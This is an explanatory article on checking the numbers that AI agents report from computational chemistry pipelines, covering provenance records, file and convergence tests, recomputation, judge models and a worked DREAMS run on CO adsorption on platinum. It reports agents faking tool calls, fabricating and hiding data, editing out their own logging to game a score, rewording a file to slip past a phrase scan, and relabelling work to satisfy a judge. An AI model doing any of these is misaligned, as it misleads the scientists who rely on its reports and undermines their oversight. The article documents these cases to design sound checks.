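# Verification checkpoints for AI-run computational pipelines

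## How an AI agent runs a calculation, and how its numbers go wrong

Computational chemistry is the study of molecules and materials by calculation. A chemist describes some atoms to a program, the program works out an energy or a structure, and the chemist reads the answer from a file. Since 2024, AI agents have taken over a growing share of this work. An agent is a language model that plans the work, calls the software and acts on the results. Some agents also write up the results. Readers then need to know both whether a number matches the file it should have come from and whether the calculation behind it was sound, because a number can match its file and still be scientifically wrong. A checkpoint is a fixed point at which people check the work, which can be after each call to a program, after each round of work or just before the final report.

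Dral, Nawaz and Ullah (2026), in *Science Done on a Machine by a Machine*, surveyed the agents that research groups have built for chemistry simulations. They found 61, of which four appeared in 2024, 17 in 2025 and 40 in 2026 up to 8 August. This count is a minimum, because the list grew from 37 to 61 while they were preparing the survey, mostly through papers that their earlier searches had missed. It also leaves out people who ask a general-purpose coding agent to run the chemistry, which is now possible.

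The jobs have also grown. Of the 61 systems, 27 had demonstrated a single calculation, 29 a whole computer experiment (planning, several calculations and analysis) and four a study from question to manuscript, while one was unclear. Agents become less reliable as they have more to decide. Aitomia, an agent from Dral's own group, succeeded on 99.6% of simple one-step tasks, but only 70.9% and 45.6% of tasks at two higher levels of autonomy. Aitomia dates from 2025 and newer agents presumably do better, so the drop matters more than the exact success rates. A long job has more places where a number can go wrong, and the chemist is less likely to look at each one.

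### One small job, from request to report

Suppose a chemist has three candidate molecules, A, B and C. She asks an agent which one fits best into the pocket of a certain enzyme, and how much energy it takes to bend that molecule into place.

The agent first prepares an input: the enzyme's structure, the three molecules, and settings such as where the pocket is and how long to search. Then it makes a tool call, which is one request to one program. According to *Materials Informatics Across the Length Scales* (2026), the model picks a tool and supplies the inputs, and its text generation pauses while the program runs. Ordinary software therefore does the calculation. When generation resumes, the model's context contains text that should be the program's output, and the rest of the run depends on what the model does with that text.

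The program in this case does docking, which means it tries each molecule in many positions inside the pocket. It gives each position a docking score, an estimate of how strongly the molecule would bind there. A more negative score means stronger binding. The estimate is rough, and *Molecular Docking of Natural Products* (Makhmutova, Remetova and Kurmantayeva, 2026) advises chemists to use scores mainly for ranking candidates, because they don't directly measure biological activity.

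The best scores in the output files are −7.21 kcal/mol for A, −8.12 for B and −7.94 for C. B leads by less than 0.2, so the agent starts another round (one cycle of proposing, calculating, comparing and deciding what to do next) and reruns B and C with a longer search. B now scores −8.38 and C scores −8.57, so C leads.

The agent uses density functional theory (DFT) for the bending question. DFT computes the energy of a set of atoms from their electron density, which is how thickly the electrons are spread at each point in space. This takes far less computation than treating every electron's interactions exactly, but it requires an approximate formula called a functional, which somebody has to choose. *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (Yang, 2026) reports that more than 200 are available. The agent picks one, computes C's energy in the docked shape and again in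 its relaxed shape, subtracts, and gets 3.1 kcal/mol.

A DFT program finds the density by iteration, because the equations that yield the density also need it as an input. The program guesses a density, solves the equations, compares the new density with the old one and repeats. The calculation has converged when the change drops below a threshold that the user chose beforehand. Chemists also say that a result has converged with respect to a setting when a finer setting barely changes the answer. For the calculations that humans ran in *TritonDFT* (2026), a paper on automating DFT with agents, the total energy had to converge to within 1 meV per atom. A meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, and an electronvolt is about 23 kcal/mol.

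Finally, the agent writes its sentence: "Compound C had the best docking score, −8.6 kcal/mol, and bending it into the docked shape takes 3.1 kcal/mol." These numbers should come from the source files, which are the raw outputs of C's longer docking search and the two DFT calculations. The 3.1 is harder to check than the −8.6 because no file contains it and it has to be calculated as the difference between two energies.

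### How often anyone checks

Outsiders seem rarely able to match a number reported by an AI agent to the run that produced it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, call this problem the verification gap. They read the full papers on 24 runnable research systems and recorded what each one released. Code was available for 83%, but only 38% released random seeds or execution traces (logs of what happened during a run). Code shows how a number could have been produced, but an outsider needs the trace to confirm which run it came from.

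Their finding on tool calls is a judgement, without a percentage. They write that the output an agent reasoned over is "seldom checked" against an independent re-execution to confirm that the tool really produced it. Their sample is mostly agents that do machine-learning research, with only a handful from chemistry and materials science, but the chemistry survey by Dral and colleagues gives no reason to expect better in that field. Most of the 61 systems they examined come without tests, and several cannot run as published because a module is missing or a file path exists only on the author's own machine.

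Ding and colleagues describe agents that skip the tool call and write a plausible result themselves. In other cases the tool runs but returns an empty result, a truncated one, an old cached copy or an error code, and the agent treats it as a success. Some agents pass tool output through a separate summarizing step, which can hide an odd result in smooth prose. In the docking job, a truncated file might lose C's best position, and the chemist would see nothing strange in the report. Ding and colleagues also cite an audit of an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though verification confirmed none.

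Some checks are deterministic, meaning that ordinary code runs the test and gives the same verdict every time. A short script could open C's docking file, read −8.57, round it and compare it with the report. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) used deterministic checks to test language models' checkable claims about chemistry against databases and physical law. They worry about this kind of error, in which a wrong formula or formation energy passes unnoticed into later decisions, and they found that detecting errors limited them more than repairing them did.

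The alternative is a judge model, a language model asked to decide whether a result, setting or claim is acceptable. A judge model can assess the meaning of a sentence, which a simple script can't, but its verdict may change from one run to the next, or be wrong every time. In the literature that Ding and colleagues review, a strong judge from 2023 agreed with human preferences about 80% of the time. Judges also gave higher marks to text they recognised as their own, so a model may be too lenient when it judges a report it wrote.

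Any check can fail in two ways. A miss is an error that the check lets through, and a false alarm is a correct result that it flags as wrong. Suppose a script searches the docking job's files for every number in the report. It raises a false alarm on 3.1, which the agent correctly calculated by subtraction, because that number isn't in the files. Now suppose the report also gives A a score of −7.9 from the longer search, which the agent never ran on A. The script misses this error because it finds C's −7.94 from the shorter search and rounds it to −7.9. Stricter matching would catch the error but probably raise more false alarms, for instance by rejecting −8.6 because the file has −8.57.

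### The kinds of error

The table lists eight ways the report on the docking job could go wrong. The examples are all invented, and the scores are in kcal/mol.

| Kind of error | Example | Could comparing the number with its source file reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsourced number | The report gives a "92% confidence" that C binds. No program computed one. | Yes. No file contains it, and no calculation from the files yields it. |
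| Copying or rounding slip | C's file has −8.57 and the report has −8.75. | Yes. |
| Stale value | The report gives B's score as −8.12, although the longer search gave −8.38. | Only if the comparison uses the latest run. The older file matches. |
| Misattributed number | The report gives −8.38 as C's score. It is B's. | Only if the comparison covers the molecule as well as the value. |
| Neighbouring-quantity error | The report calls 3.1 the cost of bending C in water. The calculation had no water in it. | Not from the value. The settings in the file could show it. |
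| Invalid calculation | The agent ran C's two shapes with different DFT settings and subtracted the energies. | No. The number follows correctly from the files. |
| Overreaching claim | "C inhibits the enzyme." | No. The scores can all be right. |
| Omitted result | A repeat of the longer search put B ahead of C, and the report leaves it out. | No. The report has no number to compare. |

Even a plain "yes" depends on somebody knowing which file to open. A's −7.9 was also an unsourced number, and the script passed it because it accepted a match from anywhere. Stale and misattributed values are even harder to catch because they do appear in the files. A check can catch them only if it is given the run and the molecule that the sentence is about.

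Dral and colleagues propose grading agents separately on whether they chose a valid procedure, executed the computation correctly, and drew conclusions that follow from what they computed. Comparing an agent's reported numbers with the output files shows whether they are the numbers the program produced. This is useful to know before evaluating the chemistry, but it doesn't by itself settle any of the three questions.

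Invalid calculations are worrying because the program may report that nothing is wrong. In *Detecting False Self-Consistency in Density-Functional Calculations*, Sotoudeh (2026) took 339 DFT calculations on magnetic oxides that had all reported convergence, and restarted each from its own result with a method that looks for ways to lower the energy. In 57 of them (16.8%), the energy fell by more than the test's threshold, so the program had stopped at too high an energy. In a smaller set of tests, cobalt oxide converged as a metal, 0.79 eV above an insulating state. The usual convergence test missed this error, and comparing an agent's report with the output file would have missed it too, because an agent that reported "cobalt oxide is a metal" would have copied the file correctly.

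Magnetic oxides are hard cases for DFT, so 16.8% is not a failure rate for calculations in general. Rerunning a calculation with a different algorithm, the obvious remedy, doesn't help if both algorithms share a bug. When Sotoudeh deliberately put an old bug back into one program, five different algorithms that shared it converged on the same wrong energy.

The invalid calculation in the table is more mundane, and ordinary code could catch it by comparing the settings of the two runs. *DREAMS* (2025), which describes an agent system for materials simulation, includes a reminder to the agent, before it subtracts two energies, that the difference is meaningless if their settings differ.

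A claim may overreach even when the calculation is correct. *Exploring the Anti-Inflammatory Potential of Saudi Propolis*, a docking study, explains why a good score does not establish binding. The scoring formula evaluates only the molecule sitting in the protein, but real binding also depends on the energy of the molecule and the protein when they are apart in solution. A molecule with a stronger affinity for the surrounding water than for the pocket will mostly stay in the water, even if it scores well. C's score of −8.57 is therefore a reason to test C in the laboratory, but no calculation supports going from that score to the claim that "C inhibits the enzyme".

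## Recording and checking each tool call

A chemist who doubts the sentence about compound C has to find the runs that produced −8.6 and 3.1. She can do this only if the pipeline kept a provenance record, which lists the tool, inputs and earlier results used to produce each value. The pipeline has to write the record during the call, because the agent may later overwrite a file or repeat a search. Testing the output at that point also keeps rework to a minimum, since nothing depends on it yet.

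### What the record holds

Each entry needs the program and its version, the inputs, the output, and the parent results, which are the earlier results that the inputs came from. It should also include a hash of every file, which is a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing even one character of a file changes its hash, so if somebody edits C's docking file after the run, its hash will no longer match the one in the record.

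For the docking job, the entries behind the agent's sentence might look like this (hashes and version numbers left out):

| Entry | Program | Inputs | Output | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Docking, longer search | Enzyme, molecule C, pocket position, search length | Best score −8.57; C's docked shape | None |
| 2 | DFT | C's docked shape, settings | Energy of the docked shape | 1 |
| 3 | DFT | C's docked shape as a starting point, settings | C's relaxed shape and its energy | 1 |
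| 4 | Subtraction script | The two energies | 3.1 kcal/mol | 2, 3 |

Entry 4 removes the false alarm on 3.1, which arose because the agent had done the subtraction in its own text. If a recorded script does the subtraction instead, 3.1 has a source like any other number. If the chemist discovers that entry 1 used the wrong pocket, she can see at once from the parents that the other three entries depend on it.

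Saved inputs also let someone else rerun the calculation. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) rebuilt every input file that a set of AI agents had written for PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water solutions, and reran all 11,007 simulations. They compared 5,009 of the new reports with the stored ones. Of these, 4,971 were identical, and the other 38 differed only in the order of their lines.

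Those 38 reports would fail a hash comparison even though their numbers hadn't changed. Hashes are good for showing that nobody has altered a stored file, but after a rerun, comparing the values makes more sense.

### Who may write to it

The record is of little use if the agent can edit it. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, Zhou (2026) recounts an experiment on a coding agent that could modify its own code. The researchers scored the agent on how rarely its model faked a tool call. The agent's code logged a marker at each real call. When the model faked a call, it copied the marker into its text, so a script counted these copies to detect faked calls. The agent removed the logging and got a perfect score, but its model continued to fake tool calls.

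So the software that runs the tools should write the record, and the agent should have no access to that software. Zhou's own pipeline, which analyses data from an X-ray telescope, uses the operating system to block its agents from accessing the checking code.

In *RADAgent*, Guo, Reddy and colleagues (2026) prevent a different problem, in which the model writes a tool's output itself. They automated a DNA-sequencing workflow with a fairly small language model on their own server. Their software stops the model's text as soon as it contains a complete tool call, runs the program, and puts the real output into the next turn.

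*IRIS* (Manna, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) restricts its language model the most. IRIS uses DFT to map how a crystal's energy changes as its atoms shift from one structure to another. The model turns the user's request into a configuration, and when a step fails it may pick a repair from a list. The model never writes a number into the stored results, and ordinary code decides whether each step succeeded. This makes IRIS less flexible, since it does one kind of study and somebody had to write its rules in advance. A general-purpose agent that decides what to calculate can't work under such tight limits, but it can still leave the record-keeping to other software.

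### Keeping unsourced numbers out of the report

Zhou's analysis agents can finish a task only by submitting a report, and ordinary code checks every number in it. A number passes if it appears in the cited output of an approved tool or in the human's original request, or if the report gives its location in a cited paper. The code also checks that each cited output still matches its recorded hash. If a report fails, the agent gets it back with the reasons.

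An agent can't cite text it printed in a command shell, or files and web pages it read, as sources. It also can't cite output from a failed call or from synthetic data, which is data made up to test a tool. The code excludes anything computed from a failed or synthetic run as well, and it needs a list of parents to do this.

Synthetic data is a danger here. In SciIntegrity-Bench, a test that Zhou cites, researchers asked seven models to work with missing or insufficient data and didn't let them answer that the task couldn't be done. The models made up data in 57.1% of runs and hid the fact in 20.6%. When the researchers allowed them to report a failure, the hidden cases fell to 3.2%, but the models still made up data in 55.6% of runs. Permission to fail seems to have made the models more open about making up data without stopping them. Zhou's prompts give the same permission, and the rule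 against synthetic sources covers runs in which permission isn't enough.

Zhou asked agents to reproduce 14 published measurements of the X-ray source Cyg X-1, running the same request six times with different models. Two runs recovered all 14. The other four reported the measurements they hadn't recovered as "not measured", which is what a researcher would want. In one of these four, an agent had computed two of the missing values in a shell session. The agent in charge of the analysis left them out because they came from a fit without background subtraction, and the rule on shell output would have excluded them anyway.

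Zhou's check searches stored results for a matching value, which leaves some gaps. The code doesn't compare numbers from papers with the papers' text, because software extracts text from PDF files unreliably. It also accepts a match from anywhere in the cited output, so B's score could still pass as C's. If the tool itself is faulty, its wrong numbers pass too.

Zhou tries to catch faulty tools before any agent can use them. The agents write new tools as they need them, and each tool has to pass automatic tests and then a review by a judge model from a different company than the model that wrote the code. Zhou tested these checks by planting 65 defects. The automatic tests stopped 18, and the judge model stopped 46 of the remaining 47. The judge also rejected 40 of 69 changes that contained no planted defect. Most of its objections to these changes pointed to real weaknesses in the code or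 its tests, but the agents had to make another attempt after each rejection.

One of the automatic tests scans for 35 phrases that tend to accompany invented results, and it is easy to get around. It once rejected a test file for containing the word "synthetic". The coding agent reworded the text and resubmitted the file, which still created two tables of hand-picked values, and the judge model approved it. The scan also missed all six planted fabrications that avoided the listed phrases, although the other tests and the judge model stopped them.

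Even a number with a complete record can be off. In Zhou's main reproduction of Cyg X-1, all 14 quantities were within three standard errors of the published values. But the ten that described how strongly the X-rays were polarized were all low, by 0.2 to 2.4 standard errors. Ten small differences in the same direction suggest a common cause, and a companion study traced it to the way the analysis weighted individual X-ray detections. The pipeline had reported the offset, but its provenance check didn't flag it because the numbers' records were complete.

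### Calculating the numbers again

IRIS checks its numbers by recomputation, which means calculating them again from the raw data. Its record links each energy to the crystal structure that produced it. For every attempt at every step, the record also includes the input hashes, any error code, the repair, and whether a rule, the model or a human chose that repair. At the end, separate code derives each reported number from the stored files by a second method. To check the coefficients of a fitted curve, for instance, it rebuilds the data set and solves the equations with a different algorithm. The run can finish only if the recomputed numbers agree with the reported ones.

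Manna and colleagues tested this by replaying the whole workflow on stored DFT energies. In a fault-free replay for caesium tin iodide, all 43 reported quantities matched their recalculated values. They then repeated the replay with one batch of jobs stopping early at its time limit. The energy check detected this, the workflow resubmitted the batch under a stored rule, and the final numbers were identical to the stored ones.

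The checks caught all 53 faults injected across six compounds. Thirty were errors that could corrupt a result, and the other 23 only tightened a limit on correct data. With the checks switched off, 14 of the 30 errors silently corrupted results, 12 crashed the run and four did no harm. The 14 silent errors are the best argument for the checks, because a chemist can at least see that something went wrong when a run crashes.

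The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because each fault reproduced a failure that the team already knew about and had in mind when building the checks. A related experiment gives a better idea of how the checks handle new failures. The team forced the system to try each repair on its lists, including bad ones, which produced 22 wrong results in the first round. IRIS stopped all of them, but seven only by comparing them with the stored correct answers, which a real run wouldn't have. In those seven, a batch of jobs had failed and the software had fitted a curve to the remaining energies. Manna and colleagues then added a rule that blocks a fit with missing energies unless a human has approved it.

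Recomputation cannot catch a wrong input shared by both routes, as Manna and colleagues point out, because both will produce the same wrong number. In a live test on barium titanate, IRIS ran 96 new DFT calculations in 34 minutes and confirmed 543 reported numbers, with every check passing at the first attempt. However, one part of the study had used a different functional from the rest. Energy differences between that part and the rest would have been meaningless, and no check at the time compared the two.

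### Testing the output files

It is better to catch a bad output before the agent uses it. The simplest tests look only at the files. After each step of Guo and colleagues' 16-step workflow, ordinary code checks whether the expected files exist on disk, whether they contain anything, whether there are enough of them, and whether they have the right basic structure. These checks don't rely on the model's report of how the step went.

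The expected number of files comes from counting the inputs when the step begins. Guo and colleagues had DNA from 476 crayfish in 952 files, two per animal. If the instructions specified 476 and somebody later added a sample, the test would be wrong. Some steps also have a quality threshold. For example, when the pipeline matches DNA fragments to a reference genome, at least 95% have to match, so the step fails if only 94% do, even if all its files are in order.

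Over 16 runs and 169 steps, this code overrode the model's result 15 times. In nine cases the model had reported failure although the files were valid, so an agent's report on its own work can evidently be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. In the other six, the model had used up its allowed tool calls on work that was already complete. Guo and colleagues estimate that the overrides saved about 4.6 hours of computing.

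These tests are weak at finding bad data, though. They caught 39 of 87 faults that Guo and colleagues planted across the workflow. In a smaller trial on the later steps, they caught nine of 11 corrupted files but also raised false alarms on 12 of 24 sound ones. They easily detect empty or missing files but sometimes miss a file that breaks off mid-line.

Comparing outputs with stored reference files worked much better and caught all 12 files that had the right structure but the wrong numbers. This method is useful for testing a pipeline on an old problem, but it can't help with compound C because it requires knowing the right numbers in advance.

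One failure in these experiments shows why file tests need to be used with the provenance record. With the file tests switched off, Guo and colleagues corrupted a data file to see how the agent would recover. The agent substituted the wrong file and reported success. A test that checks only for a non-empty output could easily pass this result. If the record includes the parent file's name and hash, the substitution is obvious.

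### Spotting a calculation that has failed

A DFT program may print an energy even when the calculation hasn't converged, so a script must check how the run ended as well as whether the file contains an energy. For barium titanate, Manna and colleagues required the energy change between steps to fall below 10⁻⁷ eV within 200 steps.

Suppose that in the calculation on C's docked shape, the energy changes by 4 × 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 6 × 10⁻⁸ eV at the last three steps, 29, 30 and 31. The last change is below 10⁻⁷ eV and the run stopped before step 200, so it passes. The calculation on the relaxed shape reaches step 200 with the energy still changing by 0.02 eV per step, so it fails. One more step could shift that energy by nearly 0.5 kcal/mol, and its final value is unknown. The reported energy needed to bend C, 3.1 kcal/mol, would therefore have no sound basis, even though both files contain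 an energy and the subtraction is correct.

IRIS responds to this failure by resubmitting the job with a more cautious method of updating the density, but that may not be enough. In an earlier campaign on bismuth ferrite, Manna and colleagues had 50 runs that hit a time limit, and 45 finished when resubmitted. Another 15 failed to converge, even with the more cautious method. The team flagged and kept those energies, but left them out of fits that needed accurate forces. A retry is worth making, but the pipeline also needs a rule for when the retry fails.

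Waiting for the end of a run can be expensive. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDFT*, describe a system for jobs that can take more than ten hours each. While a job runs, ordinary code reads its log every ten minutes and looks for four signs of trouble:

- the iteration for the density isn't converging
- the energy swings up and down
- the forces on the atoms have stopped improving
- the output contains a known error message

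A language model reviews the job only when one of these rules raises a concern, or after every fifth check as a precaution. It receives the last 30 lines of the convergence log with the settings and some context, and decides whether to continue, accept the result or stop the job. Yang and colleagues report about 50 rule-based checks and one to four model calls for a typical job. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a call after every fifth check, which would make about ten calls, but in either case most checks use only the rules.

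If the model stops the job, another agent proposes new settings and retries the step up to three times. The software archives the failed run's folder before each retry. This is good practice for any pipeline, because otherwise the retry overwrites the evidence of what went wrong.

AutoDFT completed between 85.3% and 94.1% of 34 benchmark tasks, depending on the model. Those figures cover the whole system, including its planning, so they don't show how many bad runs the four rules catch. A run can also pass a convergence test and still be wrong, as happened with some of Sotoudeh's magnetic oxides.

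### What agents do unprompted

Recording and checking each tool call would be unnecessary if agents checked their tools' output themselves. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) tested whether they do, using arithmetic word problems and a calculator that was wrong on 15% of calls. The wrong results were plausible, such as a whole number that was off by one or two or had two neighbouring digits swapped. The prompt told the models to use the calculator and didn't warn them that it could be wrong.

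In a pilot with six models, the share of runs in which a model repeated a calculation ranged from 0 of 22 to 11 of 30. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and instead of calling the tool again, the model carried on with 6 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Adeniji and colleagues call this a silent override. It kept the answer correct but made the record less reliable, because the report relies on a value that the cited tool call didn't produce. A value lookup would probably flag the correct 6 and pass the incorrect 5.

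They then gave five models chemistry questions that required looking up the energies of molecules and often doing sums with them. A model can't work out a molecule's energy on its own, so it can't notice when a lookup is slightly off. The calculator was as unreliable as before, but none of the models re-checked it on chemistry, though several had done so on arithmetic. Presumably they had caught errors in the word problems because they already knew roughly what the answers should be, which they didn't for sums of unfamiliar energies. If so, agents are least likely to check a calculation when they can't estimate its result, which is when a chemist most needs them to check it.

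The counts of re-checks are rough. The software counted a re-check only if the model repeated exactly the same call, and human reviewers often disagreed with its labels (agreement was 0.29, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Repeating a call was also unusually effective here because the calculator's faults were random. Repetition would not reveal a wrong pocket position in a docking program, because the program will give the same wrong score every time.

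An agent can also have the correct output and not use it. In the PHREEQC study, Zhang and colleagues gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions to answer by running the simulator. PHREEQC writes its results to a report, and an agent can also request a second file with chosen values at higher precision. When the agents received the report as a file with a table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left it unopened in 42% to 60% of runs and mostly answered from the files they had requested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the report unopened in about a tenth of its runs.

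This caused errors because the agents didn't round properly. In one question, the report gave the correct pH of 2.751, and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 truncated the value and chose 2.750. GPT-5.2 also truncated in 26 of the 35 runs where doing so would lead to a wrong option, compared with one of 35 for Sonnet. The expert who wrote the questions separately reviewed GPT-5.4's mistakes and found that in 12 of 55, the agent's output contained the right value but the agent hadn't used it.

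To rule out the simulations as the cause of the lower accuracy, Zhang and colleagues froze GPT-5.2's runs just after the first successful simulation, then continued each one both with the report pasted into the model's context and with the table of contents instead. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 9.4 percentage points lower with the table of contents.

They also found that telling the agents to answer from the report almost eliminated the skipping, while telling them to round correctly had no effect. With the effective instruction, agents that saw the right value gave it 99% of the time. These models are no longer the newest, and later ones may round better, but the instruction adds only one sentence to a prompt. Similarly, if two files hold the same quantity, the provenance record should identify which one to use.

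### When the source file is itself invented

Everything so far assumes that a real program produced the source file. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) describes a case where that seems false. Agents4Science was a conference for research done largely by AI, and the audit concerns a paper on finding new catalysts with a language model. The paper reported DFT results, including a finding that 82% of its candidate materials were stable. The auditor was also an AI agent, Claude Code, but it quoted the lines of code it objected to, so readers can judge them.

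The code added a random number to a fixed one instead of running DFT. For example, it set the formation energy to −0.5 plus a random value between −0.3 and 0.3, under a comment that read "Mock DFT results for demonstration". The stability check also used random values, and the auditor found no folders with completed DFT runs.

The audit doesn't support the conclusion that the paper's numbers came from the random-number generator. The paper counted a material as stable if its energy was less than 50 meV per atom above that of the most stable alternative. The code has two random formulas for this energy difference, and on average they would put about 25% and 50% of materials under the limit, well short of the paper's 82%. The submission also included data files with values to 16 decimal places, which no part of the code could have produced. Agents4Science lists manual calculation, different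 code and fabrication as possible origins, but readers can't tell from the submission which it was.

Those data files would pass several of the checks in this section. They exist, they aren't empty, and a script could match the paper's figures to them digit for digit. A hash would show only that they hadn't changed since it was made. Running the code twice would reveal the random numbers, unless the author had fixed the seed, but it wouldn't test a file that already existed. Tracing the files to their source would reveal the problem, because no DFT run produced them. If the software that launches the DFT program had written the record, there would be an entry for each run with its inputs and raw output, and the chemist could ask to see the one behind the 82%.

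## Checking the settings behind a number: a surface-chemistry run worked through

A provenance record can show that compound C's 3.1 kcal/mol came from two real DFT runs and list their settings, but it can't show whether anyone had a good reason for choosing those settings. They need a separate check because a DFT program will usually run even with poor settings and print an energy that looks like any other.

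DREAMS, the materials-simulation system that reminds its agent not to subtract energies computed with different settings, had no check on those settings in its July 2025 version. In a 2026 revision, the developers added an unusually thorough one, which they call a safety guard. It tests settings at each tool call and again before accepting a report. The developers also published a detailed log of one run in which the guard stopped the agents several times, and they compared guarded runs with unguarded ones.

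### The calculation

The run concerns carbon monoxide (CO) on platinum, a standard test case for DFT. It uses the Pt(111) surface, where the atoms pack most tightly, in a pattern of triangles. A CO molecule can stand on top of one atom or sit in the hollow between three. The developers asked for the energy difference between the lowest-energy on-top and hollow positions, with CO on a quarter of the sites.

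That difference comes from two adsorption energies, one for each site. An adsorption energy is the energy change when the molecule attaches to the surface:

E(adsorption) = E(slab with CO) − E(clean slab) − E(free CO)

The slab is a few layers of platinum standing in for a whole crystal. The program repeats it endlessly in every direction, with a gap of empty space between one slab and the next. Five settings need testing before anyone can trust the energies:

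- **Energy cutoff.** The program describes the electrons by adding up simple waves, and the cutoff limits how fine those waves can be. Its unit here is the rydberg (Ry), about 13.6 eV.
- **K-point spacing.** This controls how densely the program samples the electron states of the repeating crystal.
- **Slab thickness.** Too few layers and the slab doesn't behave like the surface of a thick crystal.
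- **Fixed layers.** The bottom layers stay frozen while the rest of the atoms move to their preferred positions.
- **Vacuum spacing.** If the gap is too narrow, the CO on one slab interacts with the slab above it.

A convergence test tries several values of one setting and compares each result with the one from the most accurate value. The agent can then use the value that needs the least compute among those whose results are within a chosen threshold of that one. If only the most accurate value qualifies, the test has failed, because a finer setting might change the answer again.

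### What happens before a tool runs

DREAMS has a planning agent and two worker agents. One worker prepares and analyses the DFT calculations, and the other submits them to a computing cluster. Every tool result goes into a registry, and the agents can't create an entry without calling a tool. *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness*, a University of Michigan page by the developers, describes entries much like the provenance records in the last section. The agent must also write down, before each call, which study the call belongs to and why it chose each value.

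Humans mark some settings as sensitive, meaning that they can change the answer appreciably. For a sensitive setting in a production calculation (one whose energy will go into the final answer), the agent must cite the registry entry that its value came from. The checks then run in this order:

1. Ordinary code confirms that the cited entry exists.
2. Ordinary code confirms that the value in the call equals the value in the entry.
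3. A judge model assesses each setting separately, using the agent's stated purpose and reasons.
4. For tools that combine several calculations, a judge model assesses the settings together. It considers whether they contradict each other, whether the calculations are comparable, and whether the whole thing makes sense.

Running the deterministic checks first makes sense because they take almost no compute and keep the judge model from evaluating an argument based on a reference that doesn't exist. The judge is still necessary because an agent can correctly copy a real value from the wrong place. For example, it might justify its k-point spacing by citing a test of the energy cutoff.

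If a call fails the check, the tool doesn't run and the agent receives the judge's reasons. A warning lets the tool run but stays attached to the result. If the check itself breaks down, for instance because of a server error, the run continues. This keeps a network fault from stopping a long job, but it also lets a call go ahead unchecked.

Arithmetic and copied numbers go through similar checks. The agent has to do arithmetic with a tool that compares every input with its registry entry. It copies numbers from earlier output with another tool, which accepts a number only if it appears there. According to the University of Michigan page, an early version of DREAMS without a guard made up final results and intermediate inputs, did arithmetic in its own text, overrode its tools and reused stale values.

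The judge applies different standards to exploratory and production work. An agent testing slab thickness may hold the cutoff at a plausible but untested value, while a production run needs a convergence test for that value. A careful chemist would work the same way, but the judge relies on the agent's label for the purpose of each call, so a wrong label could let an untested value into a production run.

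### What happens before a report is accepted

A DREAMS report links each number to a named quantity and to one registry entry. The planning agent must list the required quantities in advance, which makes it harder for a worker to leave out an inconvenient result. Ordinary code compares each number with its entry, and a judge model then checks whether the entry is the right kind of source for that quantity. Zhou's check, by contrast, accepted a matching number from anywhere in the cited output.

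The report judge then works backwards from the energy difference to the adsorption energies, then to the DFT runs behind them, and then to the tests that supplied the cutoff and the other settings. At each call along the way, it reassesses each setting's part in producing the reported number.

The report judge applies the same rules as the tool-call judge, which evaluates one call and doesn't follow the references back through earlier work. The report judge has the whole chain, so it may reject something that passed before, and its verdict decides whether the report stands.

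A rejected report comes back with repair instructions. They forbid the agent to drop the required quantity, or to search the registry for another entry with the right value and cite that instead. If the agent recalculates one result, it must also rerun everything that used the old one, so that the new report doesn't contain stale values.

### Two settings, followed through the run

The agents first tested cutoffs from 40 to 80 Ry. The result was still changing by more than the threshold at 80 Ry, so the selection tool registered no recommended value. The agents tried to register 80 Ry, a value they had chosen, as if a tool had computed it, when the obvious next step was to test higher cutoffs. The guard rejected the entry. The planning agent then postponed the report on the cutoff and kept 80 Ry as a provisional value.

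The k-point test ran at 80 Ry and passed. Before the test of slab thickness, the tool-call judge stopped a script because the agent had labelled it as production work without having tested 80 Ry. The agent relabelled the script as part of a test, and the judge approved it. The new label was accurate, but it's a little uncomfortable that changing the label was enough. But the report judge later warned that the thickness report presented 80 Ry as a tested value when it was only an input.

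That warning led to a second test, from 85 to 100 Ry, which gave 95 Ry as the converged cutoff. The agents repeated the k-point and thickness tests at 95 Ry, and both passed. So the agents could explore with an untested cutoff, but the guard kept that cutoff out of the final answer.

For the test of fixed layers, the report judge gave a different kind of warning: the adsorption energy would now combine runs with different settings. Some calculations with CO on the slab had failed to converge, so the agents had rerun them with a more stable way of updating the electron density. They hadn't changed the clean-slab calculations, which had already converged.

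The planning agent overruled this warning. It argued that the cutoff, the k-points and the other physical settings were identical, and that the changed ones affect only how the program reaches the answer. That is usually true, but the route can also determine which state the program settles in, and some of Sotoudeh's magnetic oxides had settled at too high an energy. Here the adsorption energies agreed within 0.002 eV across the test, which supports the planner's decision. A human reviewing the run should still read such decisions, since one language model was dismissing another's objection. DREAMS keeps both the warning and the reply.

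Vacuum spacing caused the most trouble. The agents had used 12 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) throughout without testing it. When they set up the production calculations, the tool-call judge rejected the value because it had no source. The agent found no test to cite, so it cited an earlier call that had used 12 Å as an input and argued that the value had been consistent all along. The judge accepted this.

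The production calculations finished and the agent submitted its report. The report judge followed the chain back to the same citation and rejected it because using 12 Å earlier did not show that it was wide enough. The judge still considered the case ambiguous, since the value was physically reasonable.

The agents then tested spacings from 10 to 18 Å. Every result was within 0.002 eV of the one at 18 Å, and the result at 12 Å differed by 0.0013 eV, so the original choice had been fine. The selection tool picked 10 Å as the adequate spacing that needed the least computation. The agents reran the production calculations with it, and the final report passed.

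In this run, the rejection led to an extra test and a second round of production calculations but exposed no error. The developers argue that the same test would be worthwhile in a campaign of thousands of calculations, where an untested setting would affect every result and an overly generous one would waste computing time on each. University of Michigan's *DREAMS-OER* describes a larger campaign of this kind that they are building. For a single study, a chemist might reasonably prefer a warning to a rejection.

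### The verified answer is physically wrong

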